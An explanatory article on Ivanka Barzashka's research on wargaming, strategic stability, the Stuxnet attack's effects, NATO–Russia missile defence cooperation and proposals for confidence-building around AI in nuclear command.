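# Ivanka Barzashka on AI, Wargaming, Strategic Stability and Arms Control

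## Barzashka's work and the ideas it rests on

Ivanka Barzashka is a scholar and entrepreneur who studies how new technologies change the risk of nuclear war. She trained in physics and international relations, and has spent much of her career trying to turn wargames, which are simulated conflicts with human players, into a research method. She has studied Iran's nuclear programme, cyber weapons, missile defence, crises between NATO and Russia and, most recently, the use of AI in wargames.

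### Career

Barzashka's early work was technical. At the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, she managed an interdisciplinary assessment of Iran's nuclear capability, according to her profile at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. *Science*, *Nature* and the BBC had featured that research by the time she was 25. She also wrote a graduate-school essay on the effectiveness of cyber weapons, using the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges as a case study. According to her biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the essay is in the top 5 percent of works scored by Altmetric, which measures how much attention research gets.

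She then moved to King's College London, where she assessed technical options for NATO and Russia to cooperate on missile defence and later completed a doctorate on missile defence strategy. The MacArthur Foundation funded her research post, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded a project on aerospace defence and nuclear risk. For that project she directed a series of wargames in 2017 and 2018 on conflict between NATO and Russia, according to a talk notice from the University of Oxford.

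The Wargaming Network, a research group at King's, was founded around the same time, though the college gives two dates. The group's own page, King's College London's *Wargaming Network*, gives 2017 and lists five founders, including Barzashka. The college's news report *Security Studies Academics Outline New Wargaming Integrity and Ethics Standards* (2021) gives 2018, which fits the fourth anniversary the network marked in December 2022 with a lecture by Barzashka. According to the notice for that lecture, King's College London's *Powering the Future of Wargaming*, she was co-director with the strategist Philip Sabin in 2018–19, director in 2019–20, and managing director from 2020 to 2022, with David Banks as academic director.

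The network's founders wanted to open up professional wargaming, which had been confined to small expert communities, mostly inside the military. Outsiders had little chance to check how wargamers reached their findings. King's College London reported that, at a US conference in 2021, Barzashka called for more basic research on wargaming and more opportunities to teach and publish it, to address problems of research integrity.

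She also made the case for wargaming in written evidence to Parliament in 2020. She noted that the UK had set up a Defence Wargaming Centre and a unit for net assessment (the long-term comparison of rivals' strengths, weaknesses and strategies), but that it was unclear how far either would be involved in that year's review of defence and foreign policy. The House of Commons Defence Committee cited this point in its report *In Search of Strategy* and asked ministers to explain what role the two bodies would play. This was a traceable but modest success, since the committee cited another witness in the same paragraph and asked only for an explanation.

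That year she and Timo Koster, a former NATO official, proposed that NATO base its grand strategy on a net assessment. The assessment would use wargames, among other methods, to test "theories of success" (accounts of how a policy is supposed to achieve its aim) in peacetime, crisis and war. Barzashka conceded that wargaming methods were still underdeveloped for this purpose, according to King's College London's *Wargaming to inform UK and NATO defence and security policy* (2020).

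Barzashka has since led projects for the Ministry of Defence's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge and advised the Cabinet Office. By December 2022 she was also chief executive and co-founder of Strand Analytica, a US–UK start-up that develops wargaming technology. She therefore has a commercial interest in the field she writes about.

Her most recent publications that are easy to find date from late 2023. Later articles or talks may well exist, and work for a ministry or a start-up often stays private, so little can be inferred from the gap about what she has been doing. But her known views on AI are about the systems of 2023.

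### Strategic stability and how it fails

Most of this work bears on strategic stability, which means that nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up their arsenals. A weapon can affect one of these incentives without affecting the other.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. A little algebra shows why it can break down even when nobody wants a war. Suppose a leader gives the value N to peace, F to a war in which the leader's own side strikes first, and S to a war in which the rival does. Peace is best and being struck first is worst, so N > F > S. If the leader thinks the rival will attack with probability p, then waiting is worth (1 − p)N + pS, while striking is worth F. Striking looks better once

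p > (N − F) / (N − S).

In an invented example, peace is worth 0, striking first −90 and being struck first −100. The leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack before launching. If a new weapon can destroy most of the rival's missiles on the ground, so that striking first is worth −40, the threshold falls to 40%. The rival can do the same calculation, and now has more reason to fear an attack and to think about launching early.

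The sketch separates two things that a new technology might change: how much a side gains by going first, and how much each side fears that the other will. Real leaders don't calculate like this, and nobody can know the value of p during a crisis.

Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons. Barzashka (2013), in *Obama's missile defence flexibility*, described a case where the incentives worked against it. President Obama called for stronger American missile defences and, in the same speech, deeper cuts in the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The Russians did not believe NATO could have both, presumably because if one side can shoot down more missiles, the other has a reason to keep more of them, even if neither plans to attack.

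Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that it would lose more than it gained. A country that keeps nuclear missiles on submarines deters in this way, since an attacker could destroy every base on land and still lose its own cities. In the algebra above, the submarines make F very bad. Deterrence can also work without retaliation or without nuclear weapons. In the lecture *Russia's Aerospace Defense Strategy and Its Implications for Strategic Stability*, Barzashka (2019) divided strategic deterrence into nuclear and non-nuclear parts and argued that defences against air and space attack help Russia strengthen it.

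A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, data exchange or joint work, that reduces rivals' fear of each other without limiting weapons. It mainly affects p. For example, if one state tells another about a missile test in advance, the other is less likely to mistake the launch for an attack. Barzashka and three co-authors similarly called for cooperation and transparency between NATO and Russia on missile defence, to avoid what the European Leadership Network's summary describes as a dangerous cycle of action and reaction in Europe.

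Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use. Perhaps the best-known example is Proud Prophet, a wargame that American officials played in 1983. It ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that ruined the world. The result shocked the participants and, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), helped turn US policy against the belief that a nuclear war could be kept limited once it had begun.

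Proud Prophet also shows why people study nuclear war through games. There is almost no data on how leaders behave once nuclear weapons are in use. Formulas can't fill the gap, because what matters most is what frightened people believe about each other. A wargame puts people in roughly the position of those leaders, so researchers can record what they do.

### How a wargame works

In King's College London's *Wargaming marches towards the mainstream* (2018), Sabin defines a wargame as "a simulation of conflict without the actual use of force". That would also cover a computer model that runs without human players, so most professional definitions also require players. US military doctrine, which *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes, requires that "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". NATO's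 wargaming handbook lists three elements: players make decisions, the game's mechanics introduce friction, and the players get feedback on the results.

A game usually runs in turns. In an invented example, two teams in separate rooms play two nuclear-armed neighbours. The organisers open the turn with a scenario, telling both teams that a radar station on the border has gone offline and that nobody knows why. The teams then make their decisions. The first team argues for twenty minutes, moves its missile launchers out of their bases for safety, and sends a message saying the move is defensive. The second team puts its air force on alert and waits.

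Next comes adjudication, in which the organisers decide the combined outcome of the players' moves by rules, by computer or by expert judgement. Here an umpire rules that the second team's satellites spot the launchers at once, but that the message arrives late. The second team therefore begins the next turn seeing missiles on the move, with no explanation for them.

If the second team now attacks, its decision partly reflects how these players read an ambiguous move. It also reflects the umpire's ruling about the message, which a different umpire might have let through. The room for such judgement varies a lot. Computer code often enforces the rules today, while in a seminar game, where players mostly talk, a human umpire may apply loose rules with a good deal of common sense, as the Naval Postgraduate School in California explains. Code is more consistent, but its assumptions can be just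 as wrong, and they are harder for a player to challenge. In both cases, an analyst needs a record of the rulings and the reasons for them. Otherwise the organisers' beliefs about war can be mistaken for findings about the players.

How much this matters depends on what the game is for. NATO divides wargames into learning games and analytical games. A learning game trains its players. If a group of officers comes away better at handling a crisis, the game has worked, even if nobody took notes. (It can still go wrong in other ways. Banks has pointed out that teachers tend to see classroom games as fun and to overlook the ethics of requiring students to take part in immersive simulations of conflict.)

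An analytical game answers a research or policy question, and its main product is data. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, describes how to run one. The organisers first settle the research question and check that a game can answer it. They write down hypotheses or expectations, then design the game around the data they need, along with a plan for capturing and analysing that data, and test both in trial runs. After the event they separate first impressions from findings that have been through the planned analysis, and they report the findings along with how much confidence they deserve.

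Barzashka's research belongs on the analytical side of wargaming. This work is demanding because a vivid game can persuade the people in the room whether or not its evidence is good. Generals who have just watched a simulated city burn will remember it, but their memory doesn't show whether another group would have acted the same way.

### AI in a crisis and AI in the study of crises

Armed forces may use AI in a real crisis to sort intelligence, suggest options or speed up decisions. Analysts may use it in a wargame to write scenarios, play a role, adjudicate moves or search the transcripts afterwards. Either use could affect nuclear risk, but judging them requires different evidence.

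*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a state that uses algorithms to process more information is more likely to spot windows of opportunity and risk. In a crisis, AI could therefore strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Better information might reassure a leader that the rival is not preparing to attack, which lowers p in the algebra above. It might also reveal where the rival's missiles are hidden, which makes a first strike more tempting.

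When AI is used in analysis, the question is whether we can still learn anything about people from the study. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025, using AI in every aspect of the game at once. According to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the aim was to find out whether human–AI teaming is viable in military wargaming. A good result would support using AI in planning and training games, but it would not show whether AI makes a nuclear crisis safer.

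The two are easy to confuse because a wargame can also be used to study AI in command. *Play to prevent* proposes experimental games to explore how decision-support AI might reshape a nuclear crisis. The confusion is greater when AI models are the players, as in a study by the scholar Kenneth Payne in which models had to reflect, forecast and then act over many turns. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes two sweeping conclusions that commentators drew from Payne's study. Some took it as proof that AI in military decision systems will open dangerous new paths to escalation. Others saw a cheap, automated replacement for human wargames. The article rejects both as misunderstandings of what wargames are.

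Another, simpler reason for caution is that a model's escalation in a game is evidence only of how it behaves in that game. Applying the result to real crises requires knowing whether a military would use such a model, what authority it would have, and whether officers would follow its advice. Claiming that models can replace human players requires knowing whether they choose as people do. A model could be a useful substitute for a general in a game but a terrible choice for a command post, or the reverse.

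Barzashka's known writing on AI is about its use in analysis. "Wargames & AI: A dangerous mix that needs ethical oversight" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) discusses, according to its summary, combining AI's analytical power with the human creativity of wargaming. Her work on how technology affects nuclear crises is about missile defence, cyber weapons and aerospace forces. Some of those arguments may also apply to AI in nuclear command, but a reader who applies them there is going beyond what she has argued.

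## Cyber weapons, missile defence and arms control

Barzashka tends to judge a weapon by what it has measurably done or by what it could do to a particular opponent. In 2013 she applied this test to Stuxnet, the best-known cyber weapon, and found that it had achieved much less than most people thought.

### Did Stuxnet work?

Stuxnet was a computer worm that targeted the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most observers believe the United States and Israel built it. Centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the attack was meant to work. For 15 minutes, the worm would speed the centrifuges up from about 1,064 turns a second to as many as 1,410, roughly the speed at which their aluminium rotors break.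 It would then wait 27 days before slowing them almost to a stop. During the attack, it would also disable the alarms that might have alerted the operators.

The security firm Kaspersky Lab initially thought Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, an essay for the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Barzashka (2013) asked whether the evidence supported such claims. She relied on inventories kept by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she called these the most credible information available on the centrifuges.

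The inspectors' reports do show that something went wrong at Natanz. The centrifuges there ran in linked groups of 164, called cascades. In the worst-hit unit, which held 18 cascades, 12 were enriching uranium in June 2009, 10 in August and only 6 in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, out of a peak of 8,692.

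Yet the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level for months. In November 2010 enrichment stopped for up to a week, but *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) found that average monthly production had still risen. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work Here's Why*.

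The plant could absorb the loss partly because its centrifuges often broke anyway. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright's group that up to 10% might fail in a year, which at the peak would be nearly 900 machines. So Stuxnet may have broken about as many centrifuges in a few months as normally failed in a year, at a plant designed to replace them quickly.

Barzashka concluded that there had been no setback during the period of the supposed attack. Datamation's *Report Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* also quotes her as saying that Stuxnet "was of net benefit to Iran". She argued that it had made the Iranians more careful about protecting their facilities, which would make another cyber attack harder, and that Iran could carry on quietly while the world believed its nuclear programme was in trouble.

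The case for greater damage predates her essay and uses much of the same data. Albright's group pointed out that the centrifuges' output was far below what they were designed to achieve, and that in 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported a later analysis in which the group called the effect "significant" but accepted that stockpiling had continued. The Iran Times reported that the group also suspected Iran was running out of the means to build more centrifuges of this type, so each loss would do more damage than the raw number suggested. The control-systems expert Ralph Langner argued that the worm was designed to cause slow attrition. At the end of 2010 he expected the true toll to be well above the 984 centrifuges then under discussion.

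Much of this disagreement is about whether to compare Iran's output with its earlier output or with what it would have been without the attack. If output grew by 20% in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 40%, Barzashka would be right that there was no setback, and Albright's group would be right that the worm slowed Iran down. Barzashka allowed that growth might have been faster without the attack. The inspectors' data can't show how much faster, but a delay of five years is very hard to reconcile with a stockpile that grew almost tenfold.

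Her claim of net benefit has weaker support. It depends on how well Iran would have guarded its plants without the scare, and on what other governments would have done if they had been less complacent. Inspectors don't measure either of these. The publisher's abstract says only that the 2009 version of the worm "may have been" of net benefit.

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes a disagreement about what cyber weapons can do. Lennart Maschmeyer thinks attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, while Jason Healey thinks states have simply not yet used these weapons when the stakes were higher. Stuxnet fits Maschmeyer's account fairly well, because it had to do its damage slowly to stay hidden, which allowed Iran to repair it. By May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch. Israeli and American strikes the next month probably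 destroyed many of them.

### How a small missile shield can unsettle deterrence

The argument over missile defence was about what a system might do years later. In 2010 NATO pledged to defend Europe against ballistic missiles, presumably Iranian ones. The interceptors would be mostly American. Russia objected that the system could eventually weaken its nuclear deterrent. This baffled many people in NATO, because Russia had far more warheads than the alliance would have interceptors.

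An invented example shows why the objection is plausible. A country has 30 interceptors, each with a 0.8 probability of stopping one warhead, so together they stop about 24. If a rival attacks with 400 warheads, the interceptors stop 6% of them and about 376 get through. But if the country with the interceptors strikes first and destroys all but 40 of the rival's warheads, the rival can retaliate with only those 40. The interceptors again stop about 24, which is now 60% of the attack, and about 16 get through.

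This makes striking first look less risky and gives the rival a reason to build more warheads. To land 40 warheads in retaliation, the rival now needs 64 to survive a first strike. If that strike destroys 90% of its arsenal, it must own 640 warheads instead of 400, an increase of 240 to offset 30 interceptors. Alternatively, the rival could plan to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack, which costs less but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

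Even in this example, the sixteen nuclear warheads that get through would be a catastrophe, and few leaders would start a war on those terms. The example also overstates how well interceptors work, because real ones have to cope with decoys. If the probability of a hit is 0.2, the shield stops only 6 of the 40 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) expected decoys and other countermeasures to defeat or badly degrade NATO's system, leaving deterrence largely intact. But it added that cautious Russian planners might still expect to lose some warheads, and would worry about a large increase in the number of interceptors.

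Barzashka took a similar view in 2013. She wrote that nobody believed the existing system threatened Russia, and that the dispute was over whether future defences could threaten future Russian forces. She did not dismiss the Russian worry as fantasy or propaganda, because American analysts had long studied how a growing defence might cause instability. American planners might one day have the same fear about Russian defences.

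### What NATO and Russia could have shared

Barzashka and colleagues from Russia, Germany and the United States worked on technical options for missile defence cooperation. Barzashka, Kadyshev and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Protecting NATO through Missile Defence Cooperation* that military planners "deal with capabilities, not reassurances". Telling Moscow that the system wasn't aimed at Russia would therefore achieve little. Cooperation might help by letting each side see what the other was building, so that neither had to plan for the worst case.

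They wanted NATO and Russia to keep separate missile defence systems and exchange information. A single system with shared control over firing had already been ruled out. NATO and Russia already shared data on aircraft near their borders, and a missile warning centre could work the same way, with links between the two sides' radars. The two sides would also regularly assess the missile threat together, hold joint exercises and eventually develop some components together. *Bridging the Missile Defense Gap*, a 2012 op-ed by the same four authors in the International Herald Tribune, added that combined data would track an attacking missile better than either side's sensors could alone. Russia had offered data from its radars at Armavir and Gabala.

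Their most striking proposal was to let Russia watch NATO's interceptor tests closely and receive telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits in flight. If this helped Russia work out how to beat the system, they wrote, "So be it". They argued that NATO would lose little if the defence really wasn't meant for Russian missiles. This is reasonable as far as Russia is concerned, but they did not address the risk that the data might reach Iran.

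By 2013 Barzashka was giving more thought to verification. Steven Pifer, in Brookings' *Missile Defense in Europe*, had suggested that the United States tell Russia every year how many interceptors it had and planned to deploy over the next decade. Barzashka thought such declarations could build confidence, but Russia would have no way to check them. She proposed inviting Russian officials to American sites to count the launchers. Observing flight tests would let them confirm the interceptors' speed, which matters because a faster interceptor can reach more missiles. An executive order could authorise the visits without a treaty, which Republicans in the Senate would have blocked. She also suggested putting the faster interceptors on land and the slower ones at sea, which would make the system more predictable because ships, unlike a base in Poland, can move closer to the paths of Russian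 missiles.

She had also become more doubtful about cooperation. The op-ed had said it could satisfy both sides. A year later she wrote that joint programmes alone might not give Moscow the guarantees it wanted, and that schemes without technical substance were unlikely to bring political benefits. Successful cooperation could also be risky. If it encouraged Russia to build better defences of its own, these might undermine the American deterrent at lower numbers of weapons, or the smaller British and French deterrents.

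Cooperation on this scale never happened. Russia had wanted each side to defend a sector of Europe, but NATO's members have a treaty duty to protect each other, and a NATO spokesman told The Moscow Times (2011) that the alliance could not outsource that duty to any partner, "no matter how trusted". Russia also wanted legal guarantees, which the US Senate would not ratify, and Congress opposed giving Russia classified data. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that the obstacles to a joint system were mainly political, because the two sides did not trust each other enough. By 2013, each side was developing its own system (Arbatov and Dvorkin, *Missile Defense*, 2013).

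The proposed radar links and joint development were supposed to create trust, but they required a good deal of it to begin with. Visits to count launchers required less and seem to have been the more promising option. The failure also had lasting effects. According to *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, worry about American defences and precision weapons led Russia to develop a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

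### Confidence-building for AI in nuclear command

Some of the guarantees Russia wanted in the missile defence talks would have been hard to inspect. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* describes a list that included observers at NATO's sites and changes to the algorithms that ran the radars. Observers can count launchers quickly, but checking an algorithm is much harder, and AI in nuclear command raises this problem on a larger scale. The proposals for dealing with it come from people other than Barzashka.

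Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the US State Department, doubted that states would agree to full arms control for AI, partly because nobody yet knew how useful or dangerous it would be. They suggested smaller steps of four kinds:

- promises not to use AI in certain weapons or command systems, or to limit its use
- common standards for testing and safety
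- hotlines and other crisis communications
- education for policymakers and exchanges of technical knowledge

Most of these measures can start small. For example, one official might state publicly that a human will always take part in launch decisions, and several governments might later turn this into an agreement.

In the more recent *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the danger depends heavily on second-strike confidence, or how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to hand decisions to a machine, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may be tempted by automatic launch. Horowitz admits that there is almost no evidence yet to test this.

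AI might reduce that confidence by combining data from drones and undersea sensors to find mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will be easy, because a mobile launcher may move before a weapon arrives and underwater communication is slow and difficult.

He also expects the risk to change over time. People may trust a new technology too much, as when an officer accepts a computer's false warning of attack. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Their trust comes to match the technology's real performance only with experience.

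Among other measures, Horowitz proposes an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed that principle in November 2024. He also suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 deal that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous misunderstandings at sea. States would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed, so that an accident would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

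These promises are harder to verify than the number of interceptors. An interceptor takes months to build and needs a launcher that inspectors can see, and its speed limits what it can hit. Software can be copied or replaced overnight. A drone under human control may look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and Horowitz notes that the level of autonomy is "not directly observable". Even inspecting the full code might not be enough to verify a promise. Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' study pointed out that the same algorithm can be fairly safe when officers treat its output as an idea to check, and dangerous when they treat it as confirmed. An inspector would have to watch the officers during a crisis to see how they treat it.

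A state that lets a rival inspect how it tests its software may also reveal weaknesses or help the rival build something better. In nuclear command, such help could be good, since a more reliable warning system on the other side makes everyone safer. Wehsener and colleagues thought that computing power was probably the easiest part of AI to verify, because governments can track the sale and shipment of processors. But inspectors can learn very little from a count of processors about whether any of them can launch a missile.

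Another difficulty, according to Horowitz, is that the states least sure of their second strike are also the least likely to promise human control. If he is right, older kinds of arms control may help. Letting a worried rival count interceptors could make it more confident that its missiles would get through, and so less tempted by automatic launch, without anyone having to inspect an algorithm. Neither Horowitz nor Barzashka makes this argument, but it follows fairly naturally from combining their work.

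## What wargames can show about escalation

Arithmetic can show why a missile shield might make a first strike more tempting, but not whether anyone would launch one because of it. Barzashka used wargames to look for evidence on that question.

### The NATO–Russia games

Barzashka directed two unclassified games at the UK Defence Academy, in May 2017 and February 2018, as the experimental part of a three-year project. According to King's College London, teams representing American, NATO and Russian perspectives faced each other in two crises, one set in the Baltics in 2020 and one in Ukraine in 2023. The players had first-hand experience of policymaking and knew military strategy and operations well.

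Even with these players, the games produced what the college called "surprising outcomes". The college didn't announce what the surprises were or how the organisers adjudicated the moves, so outsiders can't tell how much the surprises were due to the players and how much to the rulings. Barzashka also wrote a game report, *Crisis in Southeast Europe 2023* (2018), presumably about the Ukrainian scenario. *Revitalize NATO's grand strategy* (Koster and Barzashka, 2020) cites the report as an example of a realistic "gray-zone" scenario, in which a state applies pressure short of open war.

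In a seminar that Oxford Talks lists for January 2019, she drew on the games to present "evidence-based propositions" about nuclear risk, deterrence and escalation. According to the University of Oxford notice, nuclear weapons and missile defences were taking on new strategic roles, and cyber and space weapons would follow. Combined with older political and military methods, they would change the logic of peacetime, crisis and war. This is plausible but too broad for two games to confirm or refute. A testable proposition would be narrower, for example that a Russian team will attack missile defence radars before it attacks troops.

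Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before the date of the Ukrainian scenario. This difference is little guide to the game's quality, because a scenario is meant to pose a problem and needn't be a forecast. RAND, an American research organisation, re-examined its own Russia games after the invasion. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) stressed that designers should clearly explain the reasons for their assumptions, so that people who use the results learn the right lessons.

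### What two games can establish

Imagine that two games both end without nuclear use. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Let q be the chance that a game of this kind ends in nuclear use. If the games are independent, the chance that both end without it is (1 − q)². The one-sided 95% limit is the largest q that would still give this result at least one time in twenty:

(1 − q)² = 0.05, so q = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78.

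So two games without nuclear use are compatible with a chance of nuclear use as high as 78% per game. Ten such games would lower that limit to 26%, and it would take 59 to get it below 5%. If one of the two games did end in nuclear use, any chance from about 3% to 97% would be compatible with that result by the same standard.

In practice the evidence is weaker still. Games in a series usually share designers and umpires, and sometimes players, so they aren't fully independent. Repeating the game also gives a better estimate only of q, the chance of nuclear use in a game, and doesn't show how close q is to the chance in a real crisis.

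A few expert games can still show that a path to escalation exists, and why people took it. Suppose the Russian team fires non-nuclear missiles at a NATO radar because it fears the radar would help NATO shoot down its retaliatory missiles. The NATO team takes this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack, and puts its own nuclear forces on alert. The Russian team sees the alert and concludes that it was right to worry. If planners had assumed that the effects of an attack on a radar would stay local, one such game would show that the assumption is unsafe. The players' notes would also show where the misunderstanding began, which might suggest a remedy, such as an agreement not to attack certain radars.

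Wargame results are easy to misread as forecasts. In December 2025, the newspaper Die Welt and a German military university ran a game about a Russian incursion into the Baltic states, with sixteen former officials, lawmakers and security experts as players. When the United States failed to lead in the game, Russia destroyed NATO's credibility and came to dominate the region within a couple of days. Estonia's ambassador to the United Kingdom called the exercise "frankly insulting", according to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'*. The game deserves little weight as a forecast, but a critic who wanted to dismiss it as a warning would have to say which step was implausible, such as the allies hesitating for that long.

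### Few expert games or many simple ones

One remedy is to run far more games. In *Science* in 2018, Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued for simple games that researchers could repeat enough times to compare the results statistically. Oberholtzer and colleagues at RAND replied in the same journal, in *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (2019), that games with unrepresentative players and rigid rules miss what matters. A student playing on a laptop hasn't spent a career learning what a launch order involves. A fixed menu of moves may also leave out improvised ones that might end a real crisis, such as a private message sent through a third country.

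RAND's history shows how much can depend on the game. In the 1950s, its mathematicians and social scientists ran separate Cold War games. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes this mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. That may well be right, but the players also differed, so the comparison can't show whether they or the games mattered more. Either way, running the mathematicians' game a thousand times might have produced very precise results that didn't reflect a real crisis.

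Barzashka's essay "Wargaming: How to Turn Vogue into Science" appeared in March 2019, two weeks before RAND's reply. A companion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Five theoretical challenges for analytical wargaming* (2019), begins with the concession that professional wargamers had made good progress with their techniques and applications. But the field needed more theoretical and practical work, because analytical wargaming still faced basic problems about what people can learn from a game and how, starting with the problem of purpose.

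A year later, Barzashka and Koster set out why games might count as evidence at all. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Past conflicts alone can't reliably test theories about future ones.
2. A theory with predictive power also has to survive a test against collective human judgement about the future.
3. Wargames can collect such judgements, about both decisions and outcomes, in situations with several actors.
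4. Analysts can therefore use wargames to help develop and test theories of how an alliance might succeed.

The second step is probably the weakest. Koster and Barzashka cite Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, but Tetlock could score forecasts against what later happened, and nobody can do that with a player's judgement about nuclear war. Twenty experts may find a theory convincing because they share the same mistake. But deterrence works through what people believe. If the experts resemble the officials who would advise a president, even a shared mistake is worth knowing about, because the president might act on it.

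Barzashka doesn't clearly belong to either side of the dispute in *Science*. She and Koster wanted to repeat games many times, as Reddie did, but with different scenarios and with policymakers and experts as players. She also chaired a public lecture by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the leading users of experimental games, according to King's College London's *Cyber and Nuclear Stability*.

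The two sides later moved closer together. In Lawfare in 2023, Bethany Goldblum and Reddie praised the "art of wargaming" and said one advantage of games is that players can deal with more of a problem's complexity than surveys or formal models allow. But academics were still working out the method, and Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider noted in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022) that political scientists had little guidance on using wargames in research.

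### A game with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a larger study, which used a cyber-nuclear wargame. Between 2018 and 2020, the researchers ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including Stanford, the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. Just over half the players were senior professionals, and 16% had nuclear expertise.

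Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power, Our State. In the first scenario, its equally strong neighbour, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and each player then filled in a survey about their reasons.

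The researchers varied only what the teams knew about hacking. They randomly assigned each team to one of four groups:

| | Rival can hack our nuclear command | Rival can't |
|---|---|---|
| **We can hack the rival's** | exploit and vulnerability | exploit only |
| **We can't** | vulnerability only | neither (control group) |

The "exploit" was a deliberately extreme cyber weapon, with a high probability of cutting off the other side's ability to launch. The researchers reasoned that if even this had no effect on players, weaker and more realistic weapons probably wouldn't either.

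The researchers had three rival hypotheses. Teams that feared a hack might use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. Uncertainty about cyber weapons might instead make teams cautious. Or teams with the exploit might trust it too much and take bigger risks.

The results fit the overconfidence hypothesis best. Vulnerability created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with the exploit behaved most dangerously. Having it encouraged nuclear alerts and aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, known as "counterforce" campaigns. The temptation to strike first seems to have mattered more than the fear of being struck first.

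Some vulnerable teams also gave lower commanders authority to launch, or relied on automated launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. Both choices could lead to accidental nuclear use. The reliance on automated launch fits Horowitz's argument that states unsure of their second strike will be tempted by automation, but it is only evidence of what players choose in a game.

To make these comparisons possible, the researchers used no umpire to adjudicate moves and no opposing team to answer them, and they began the second scenario the same way whatever a team had done in the first. This limited what the games could show about escalation, which is largely a matter of one side responding to the other. Schneider and colleagues were aware of this. They noted that many teams wrote conditional plans ("if Other State does this, then we would do that") and that some players were saving the exploit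 for later, so the players were at least thinking ahead. But the games did not test whether players would have kept to those plans against a live opponent. Barzashka's games, which had opposing teams, were better suited to showing that.

The sample is also smaller than the number of participants suggests, because people in a team decide together. The study has at most 115 independent decisions, or about 29 for each group. If 20% of the teams in one group and 40% in another had attacked the rival's nuclear forces, the margin of error on the difference would be about 23 percentage points, so even a doubling could be due to chance. The study would detect large effects but could easily miss small ones.

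There is some evidence that the players took the game seriously. In an online version, 97.5% of them correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who took an identical survey. Using invented countries helped officials take part without revealing secrets about their own, but 59% of players still had a particular real country in mind, with answers ranging from India and Pakistan to Venezuela. An average over such players may suit a general question about cyber weapons, but it would be a poor guide to what NATO and Russia would do over the Baltics. A detailed game with regional experts is better suited to that question.

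### Wargames in British and NATO strategy

Barzashka wanted governments to use wargames to question their own assumptions. In her 2020 evidence to Parliament, she urged the UK government to consider "fundamental changes to the way it analyses strategic problems" because, King's College London reported, the country had to compete with several adaptive opponents with long-term strategies. She also argued that the defence review could benefit from new analytical methods that the government wasn't using.

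The House of Commons Defence Committee asked about the wargaming centre and the net assessment unit, and recommended that ministers set out how they would challenge the assumptions behind the UK's defence strategy. In a reply the committee published that October, the government said the review had used evidence and expertise from both bodies. It said that findings from existing wargames had informed the assessment of risk, and that the wargaming centre had helped shape a senior exercise in early September.

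This settled that the two bodies were involved, but it is less clear whether they made any difference, because ministers gave no example of an assumption that a wargame had overturned. A ministry can easily use wargames to illustrate a strategy it has already chosen. Better evidence of their influence would be a game in which the strategy did badly, followed by a change of plan.

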